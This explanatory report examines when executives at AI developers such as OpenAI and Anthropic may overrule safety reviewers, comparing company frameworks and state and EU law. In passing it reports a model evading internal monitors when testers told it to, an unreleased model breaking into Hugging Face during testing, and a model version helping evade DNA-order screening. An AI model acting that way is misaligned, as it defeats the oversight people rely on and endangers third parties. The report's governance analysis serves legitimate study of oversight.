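# When company leaders may overrule safety reviewers at AI developers

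## What it means to overrule a safety reviewer

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models, employ specialists who test each new model for dangerous abilities and judge whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The specialists usually advise and an executive usually decides, so the executive may release a model that the specialists would have held back. People disagree about whether executives should have that power. Some think leaders who answer for the whole company should decide, some think the specialists need a veto, and others would let leaders overrule the specialists only on conditions stated in advance.

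The dispute matters in practice in late 2026. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at two leading developers worry about their companies' unreleased models.

There is little evidence on how such disagreements turn out, because AI developers have had written rules for these decisions only since September 2023. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews draft regulations from expert US agencies, has a much longer record. Its generalist staff have changed, delayed and returned the work of toxicologists, engineers and other specialists since 1981, and scholars have had decades to study the effects.

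### From training to release

A developer trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, then refines it with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model practises tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published frontier AI safety policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe unless the developer adds protections. Nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

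OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient policy to follow from start to finish, though *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun to replace it. The 2025 version covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. The testers use a variant that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. If doubt remains, they can add slower tests, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies.

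The results go into a Capabilities Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "Critical" level could create unprecedented risks of such harm.

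If the model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes how this release could lead to the harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone they name, decides whether to release the model.

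OpenAI's Astra model followed this path in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. During further testing, in an assessment led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

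Some risk remained. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other layers of protection had to catch the remaining 8.5%. On release day, OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Somebody had to judge the remaining risk acceptable. All three announcements use "we" and omit what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, so a reader cannot tell from them whether reviewers and executives agreed.

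Other reviewers work outside the company. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested a later model for OpenAI. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Its main finding was that, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that catch dangerous orders of synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio's role was to inform OpenAI, which responded by supplying an updated version that refused every such request.

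### Who judges, who decides, and what happens if they disagree

A safety reviewer is a specialist, inside or outside the developer, whose job is to judge whether a model or its safeguards are safe enough. OpenAI's advisory group and SecureBio's virologists are examples. Generalist leadership means the people who are responsible for the whole organisation rather than one kind of risk, such as a chief executive in a company or a central office in a government. A chief executive may know a great deal about AI, but is a generalist here because the job also covers revenue, customers, rivals and the model's possible benefits as well as its harms.

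In an advisory review, safety reviewers make a recommendation that leadership may reject. Reviewers have a veto only if they can stop an action and no one else in the organisation can reverse their decision. Many apparent vetoes are therefore advisory. If a chief executive or a board can lift the reviewers' hold on a release, the reviewers have no veto, even if lifting the hold would be awkward.

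A lot also depends on what happens by default if reviewers and leaders do not agree in time. Suppose a company has announced a launch for Monday and the reviewers have not finished. If the model launches anyway, the reviewers have to object early and persuade someone, but if it waits for their sign-off, they can block it by doing nothing. That gives them something close to a veto, whatever their formal authority. OpenAI's framework prevents this by allowing leadership to decide without the advisory group, which cannot "filibuster".

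An override, finally, is a decision by leadership to act against, or without, the judgement of safety reviewers.

### An invented release

An invented case helps to pin down what the two sides may be disagreeing about. Releasing a certain model is worth 1 unit to its developer. If the safeguards fail, the failure costs society 100 units. Write *p* for the chance of failure. The expected loss is then 100*p*, and the release does more good than harm when

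1 − 100*p* > 0, or *p* < 1%.

The break-even chance of failure is therefore 1%. The reviewers put the chance at 2%, so the expected loss is 2 and the release is a net loss of 1. The leaders put it at 0.5%, so the expected loss is 0.5 and the release is a net gain of 0.5.

The leaders and the reviewers accept the same costs and benefits, and neither side is reckless. They differ only in their estimate of the risk, which matters here only because the break-even point lies between the two estimates. If the reviewers had estimated 0.9%, they would still have thought the leaders too optimistic, but both sides would have agreed to release.

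The example leaves out what customers gain. If they gain 2 units, the break-even chance rises to 3%, and the reviewers' own estimate then favours release. The example also assumes that the leaders count society's loss in full. A developer that considered only its own interest and expected to bear only a tenth of the damage would break even at 10%, so it would release the model even if it accepted the reviewers' 2%. Better tests would not settle that disagreement, because it is about who bears the damage.

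Real reviewers also seldom have such an exact number. The standard in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it specifies no probability. In the published history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Estimates can also be badly wrong. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

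### Six ways to override

Leaders who want the hypothetical release to go ahead have at least six ways to get around the reviewers' 2% figure, and most don't require saying no to anyone.

- They can reject the recommendation. The reviewers advise against release, the chief executive reads the advice and releases anyway. If the company keeps records, it is at least clear afterwards who thought what.
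- They can decide without asking. The reviewers never give an estimate, or give it after the launch. This is easiest when leaders can class a new version as a minor update that needs no fresh review. (OpenAI's framework leaves doubtful cases of that sort to the advisory group.)
- They can cut the time or the staff for review. Reviewers with two days in place of two weeks may miss the flaw and report 0.5% in good faith. SecureBio took four days to deliver its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra.
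- They can redefine the threshold. If the company's limit is a 1% chance of failure and leaders move it to 3%, the reviewers' 2% passes and nobody has contradicted them.
- They can rewrite the rule. The limit stays at 1%, but exceeding it used to stop a release and now obliges the company to publish an explanation.
- They can replace or reorganise the reviewers. A new panel may arrive at 0.5%, or the old one may find itself reporting to the head of product. Leaders need not dismiss anyone if, as at OpenAI, they appoint the panel for one-year terms.

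Changes to thresholds and rules are the hardest to classify, because developers often have good reasons for them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be true, but a company might also give that reason if the old deadline had become inconvenient. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the change was meant to track the danger it had in mind more closely.

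Larger revisions raise the same difficulty. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, adding published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI announced its own rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it first warned that Astra might be Critical and two weeks before it confirmed this. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Changing a rule while a model is being reviewed under it looks bad, but OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, and it argued in August that a document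 dating mostly from 2023 no longer fitted its systems.

A revision is an override when leaders make it against the reviewers' judgement or without seeking it. Outsiders can rarely see whether that happened, and none of these revisions proves that it did. Timing is a weak clue. A change is more suspicious if it is made after someone knows which model it will let through.

The bar can also move because of what competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The rationale is that safeguards should depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. If leaders and the advisory group disagreed about how much risk a rival had already created, leaders could overrule the group on that point without disputing its view of the model itself.

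### Overruling towards caution

Leaders can also be more cautious than reviewers. If the estimates in the invented case were swapped, with the reviewers at 0.5% and the leaders at 2%, the leaders would hold the model back. They may have heard something the reviewers have not, such as a government warning, or they may trust the tests less. If the reviewers were right, the delay gives up an expected gain of 0.5. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, even if its policy does not require a pause.

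Companies do make cautious decisions publicly, but it is usually unclear whether their leaders went further than the reviewers had advised. OpenAI decided in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as having High biological and chemical capability and turned on the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. In September 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the company had withdrawn GPT-6.1. Reviewers could have proposed either decision, and it would count as an override only if they had been willing to accept a less cautious one.

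Even if specialist reviewers had a veto, leaders could still overrule them to be more careful, because a veto lets reviewers stop a release but not force one.

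## What AI developers' own rules say about the last word

At OpenAI and Anthropic, specialists assess the risk and executives decide what to do about it. Neither company gives its safety reviewers a veto. Their rules differ mainly in whether leaders must consult the reviewers, when a board must agree, who may change the rules, and how much ordinary employees can find out.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

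OpenAI describes its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional group of company leaders. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms and may reappoint them. The chair makes the final decision on anything the group has to settle. A recommendation can therefore reflect one person's view, and OpenAI's framework has no provision for a vote or for sending minority opinions upwards.

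The group approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm. It can also ask for slower and more thorough tests, and for outside experts' opinions on the evidence. These powers affect what leaders see before they decide, but the chief executive or the designated deputy makes the final decision and also provides the resources for carrying out the framework. Safeguards can take substantial resources. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing a model needs.

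Two parts of OpenAI's framework are hard to reconcile. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and the advisory group judges whether they do. This alone would let the group block a release by finding the safeguards insufficient, but leadership can reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI did not specify whether leaders who do so must first conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. They probably must, since the requirement applies to the whole company. If so, a chief executive who disagreed with the group's finding could release the model, but one who agreed that the safeguards were insufficient could not.

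OpenAI's rules halt work on Critical models, but its 2025 framework lists example safeguards only for High capability. Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had updated the framework, and OpenAI described the safeguards that a Critical model requires in the same announcement where it confirmed that Astra was one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause in August as the company's first of any part of AI development over safety concerns.

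OpenAI promised to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It did not promise to document why leadership rejected a recommendation. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, which would let them compare the advice with what the company did. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for the decision, but it has not committed to publishing the group's advice. Any employee can also report a suspected violation of the framework, but a chief executive who rejects the group's advice has not violated it.

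### OpenAI's board

The board can reverse leadership's decisions or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Under the 2025 framework, however, a release does not have to wait for the committee's review, and it goes ahead unless directors intervene. Directors can still withdraw a model after its release, but that does not undo what people have already done with it.

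The committee gained more explicit powers in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California set terms for OpenAI's reorganisation as a public benefit corporation. Under the terms Delaware announced, the committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require further safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

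The committee holds the closest thing to a veto in OpenAI's rules, but its members are directors, not the specialists who test the models. They depend on leadership for much of their information, and nothing in the 2025 framework requires anyone to tell them when leadership rejects an objection from the advisory group.

OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which sets out how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

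When OpenAI accepts the risk that remains, it also documents why, and notes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. Recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". A chief executive who went against the group would have to explain why the risk was acceptable, but would not have to rebut the group's reasoning.

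The new document did not change who has the last word. For details of who decides on a release, it refers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the addition. The document also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for complying with the European code. That board's directors oversee these risks for European purposes. Material changes to the document go to them and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than a right of approval.

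Changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as a release. The advisory group reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The executives the framework constrains can therefore amend it unless the board stops them.

The people involved in OpenAI's safety process have been changing too. Under the 2025 rules, the head of OpenAI's safety organisation oversees the framework with the advisory group. In July 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that a single executive would take charge of both research and safety. That executive may have to argue for a model as head of research while questioning it as head of safety. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to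 *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic gives the last word to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The current rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as the newest version on 2 December.

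The main document in the process is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all of the company's publicly available models and some that only its own staff use. Each report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the argument and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
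3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They decide whether the assessment is adequate, and they decide on any development or release plans that depend on it.
4. The two of them promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

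The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If both have to agree, the officer can block a release that the chief executive wants. Whether that amounts to a veto depends on who can replace the officer, which the policy also does not cover. The officer is also not a typical safety reviewer, because the job combines a reviewer's duties with a manager's. It includes approving releases, interpreting the policy, proposing changes to it and making sure the work has enough resources.

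The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic (2026) gives some idea of what the two decision-makers approve. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, builds an argument out of eight numbered claims. One is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". A reader can't check claims like these against a pass mark, so there is a lot of room for a specialist and an executive to disagree in good faith. (The section also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model.)

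Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, so it may release a model between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than any it has analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of the model's risks. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must then discuss whether internal deployments that no report had covered still seem reasonable. This discussion may improve later decisions, but it comes too late to stop those deployments.

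An override could be hard to spot in this process. Suppose the specialists' draft calls a risk moderate, and the chief executive persuades them to call it low. The final report is then consistent with the decision to release, and nobody appears to have overruled the specialists. The internal comments are the main protection against this, because the board and the Trust receive them with the report. A specialist who wants directors to know about a disagreement would do well to put it there.

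At least 200 employees receive the full report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all of them received the full report. Anthropic said it narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the decision in question. If the complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

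### What Anthropic's board and Trust can do

The board and the Trust ordinarily learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests on marginal risk, meaning that it depends heavily on what rivals' models already do.

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Without such a demand, Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if the report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and, in its public version, leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important.

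The outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They are free to publish their disagreements but cannot delay a release. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments may appear about five weeks after the directors receive the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the directors begin their own, which would make that review much more useful to them.

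Anthropic's leaders have less freedom than OpenAI's to change their own rules. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. This process still allows a major retreat, such as the February 2026 rewrite, but executives cannot quietly lower a threshold on their own.

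### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy required the company to pause work if specialists found that a model had reached the next capability level and the safeguards were not ready. Leaders could dispute the finding or change the policy, but they could not accept the finding and continue the work.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding standards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic explained that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

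The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that the model will not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including users backed by the most capable states. Anthropic's own plan for these models is mostly a list of work: it will complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish the results. Anthropic does not promise to stop if the argument is still unconvincing after this work.

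Anthropic's main reason is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid, because nobody knew in advance which controls would work.

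A further defence is that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author stresses that the views are personal and not Anthropic's, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, people who thought the company had bound itself had misread the policy.

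The main objection is that the new requirements produce information without obliging anyone to act on it, so a company can publish a frank report about the danger and keep training. A commitment that depends on rivals' behaviour is also weakest when competition is most intense, which is when executives face the most pressure to overrule their reviewers.

The defenders are right that the old rule was not a veto, since the board could change it. But to go ahead without adequate safeguards, Anthropic's leaders would have had to break a public promise or rewrite it, and either would have attracted attention. Now they can go ahead by approving a Risk Report that explains why the benefits justify the risks. How much weaker the constraint is now depends largely on how candid those reports are, and on whether the board and the Trust would ever refuse to approve one.

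Anthropic kept two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its overall efforts to reduce risk at least match theirs.

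Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together in AI development and one of them is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy with that situation in mind, and that is also when its reviewers would have the most to worry about.

The commitments also depend on which models count as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the change. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, so doubled progress would bring growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

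This threshold is high, and Anthropic has adjusted its definition twice since February. In July it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the doubling test, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would otherwise be. The company reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. A reviewer worried about how much the company already relied on AI researchers might want the commitments to apply sooner.

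On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also wrote that it had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. These steps are cautious, but the pause is voluntary and Anthropic's leaders can end it when they choose.

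### When a rival's model changes the answer

Both companies allow for marginal risk, and they guard against its misuse in different ways.

Suppose models already on the market create a 5% chance of some catastrophe, and a new model would raise this to 5.5%. A company that considers the total risk may hold the model back, while one that considers only its own contribution may release it because it adds just half a percentage point. The second approach can be reasonable, because holding the model back would still leave a 5% risk. But if five companies reason this way and each adds half a point, the total rises to 7.5%, even though no company had to justify more than half a point.

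OpenAI's leaders may relax safeguards because of a rival's model only after rigorously confirming that the rival's protections are weaker. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. Leadership makes this decision, as in the usual process. At an earlier stage, the advisory group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

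Anthropic puts more weight on who decides. It must get approval from the board and the Trust. It must also explain in the Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, Anthropic must acknowledge this even if the model's marginal contribution to risk is small. Unlike OpenAI, it has not promised to stay safer than a careless competitor, but it has promised to keep its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

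Anthropic's version seems better at preventing a hasty override, because two more bodies have to agree before the company goes ahead. But this extra approval is required only when marginal risk plays "a major role", and the policy does not specify who judges that. A chief executive who expected the Trust to refuse could argue that the absolute risk was low enough on its own. OpenAI's conditions are harder to avoid in that way, but the company's leadership certifies that they are met.

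### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers also had frameworks in 2025. Microsoft's, from February, resembles OpenAI's in that staff make a recommendation and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft also committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

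Google DeepMind's framework from the same month relied more on committees. Corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council were to approve the response when a model reached an early-warning threshold. Meta said it would not release a model it rated high risk and would stop developing one it rated critical. xAI planned to designate "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, such as cyberattacks, but their role would be advisory at most if they had no say over release.

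### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compared

The table covers the two companies with the most detailed rules. "Not specified" means the company's safety policy has no rule on the point, although a board may have general powers under company law.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | The chief executive or a designated deputy appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair | Not specified for internal specialists or the Responsible Scaling Officer; the Trust approves the choice of outside reviewers |
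| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designated deputy, with or without the group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can reverse the decision? | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | Not specified |
| Must leaders record an override? | They must document why the remaining risk is acceptable, but not why they rejected the group's advice | They must share their decision and the internal comments, but need not explain why they departed from the specialists' view |
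| Who learns of it? | Employees who ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, within limits; the committee, if it demands a report | The board and the Trust; employees see the final report but not necessarily the comments |
| Who can change the rules? | Leadership, after hearing the group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the Trust |

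## What laws and government evaluators can and cannot block

None of the main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, gives safety reviewers a veto. They mostly require a developer to describe how it handles dangerous models and then follow that description. If the description lets executives make the final decision, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do, an executive who overrules the reviewers has complied with it. Governments have more power over the company as a whole. In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw a model, although it had no law written for that purpose.

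### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they make a new frontier model available, send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

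The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and the internal governance practices that ensure staff follow the process. The law lets each company design that governance, so a framework would comply whether it let the chief executive decide alone or let a panel of virologists block any release.

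SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own rules. If a framework promised that no model would launch without the reviewers' approval, and the chief executive launched one anyway, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives some legal force to a veto that a company has chosen to grant. But the maximum is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the top tier, and the company could drop the promise first, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can't breach a rule that lets their leaders reject the reviewers' advice.

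The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the invented release, the reviewers put the chance of failure at 2% and the leaders put it at 0.5%. The leaders may publish their own figure if they hold it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but not if they privately accept the reviewers' figure. A written dissent could be used as evidence against them, which gives them a reason to take dissent seriously but, unfortunately, also a reason to prefer that reviewers not put it in writing.

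New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

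Legislators in New York and California had earlier passed stronger bills. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed on amendments that removed the ban. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a similar ban, and signed SB 53 a year later. Under either ban, a reviewer's written finding of unreasonable risk would have created a serious legal problem for whoever released the model. Reviewers still would not have had a veto, because the company would have judged its own risk first.

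Illinois's SB 315, also in effect from the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Yearly audits are poorly timed for stopping a release. OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven weeks apart, so an annual auditor would mostly examine models that customers already had. The auditor might still discover that leaders had skipped a review the framework required.

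### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU comes closest to imposing a duty to stop. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out safety and security commitments. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

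A company that signs the Code must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the release, or withhold or withdraw the model. This is firmer than Anthropic's current policy, under which leaders can proceed by explaining why the benefits justify the risks. However, the company writes the criteria and judges whether they are met. If reviewers find a risk unacceptable and the chief executive does not, the Code lets the company decide whose judgement counts.

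The Code is more specific about who does what. Signatories separate the people who own a risk, such as a head of research, from those who monitor it, those who oversee it at board level and those who audit the whole arrangement. The monitor is an executive who does not run core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research or product development. OpenAI's reported decision in July 2026 to put one executive in charge of both research and safety would be hard to reconcile with this, unless somebody else holds the monitoring role. The Code does not give the monitoring executive power to stop a release.

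Signatories must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their own frameworks. They must give the result, including any departures and the reasons for them, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each new model, they send the office a report on why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. The office does not have to approve the report before the release.

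The Commission can intervene afterwards. Its enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models and recalling them, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, a far better deterrent than California's. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but in Europe too the decision to act is made by generalists, in this case at the Commission.

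### Protection for reviewers who object

The laws help more when a reviewer whom leaders have overruled wants to tell someone. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes an internal safety reviewer almost exactly. A developer may not punish them for taking certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

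The law protects employees' reports only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An override that the company's framework allows is not a violation, so a reviewer who reports one would have to rely on the second ground. A 2% chance of failure might not qualify. The law doesn't cover outside reviewers, such as SecureBio's staff, or disclosures to a journalist.

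Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and, at least every quarter, share the reports and the company's responses with directors and officers, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations*. This may matter more than the right to go to the attorney general, because a reviewer at OpenAI, for instance, can use the channel to make sure that directors hear of an override. But a quarterly report could easily reach them after the launch.

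European law covers more people. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The Code adds a commitment not to retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks they reasonably believe are real. These protections make it safer for a reviewer to object, but they don't delay a release or stop leaders from going ahead with it.

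### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives a more critical summary of the terms: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

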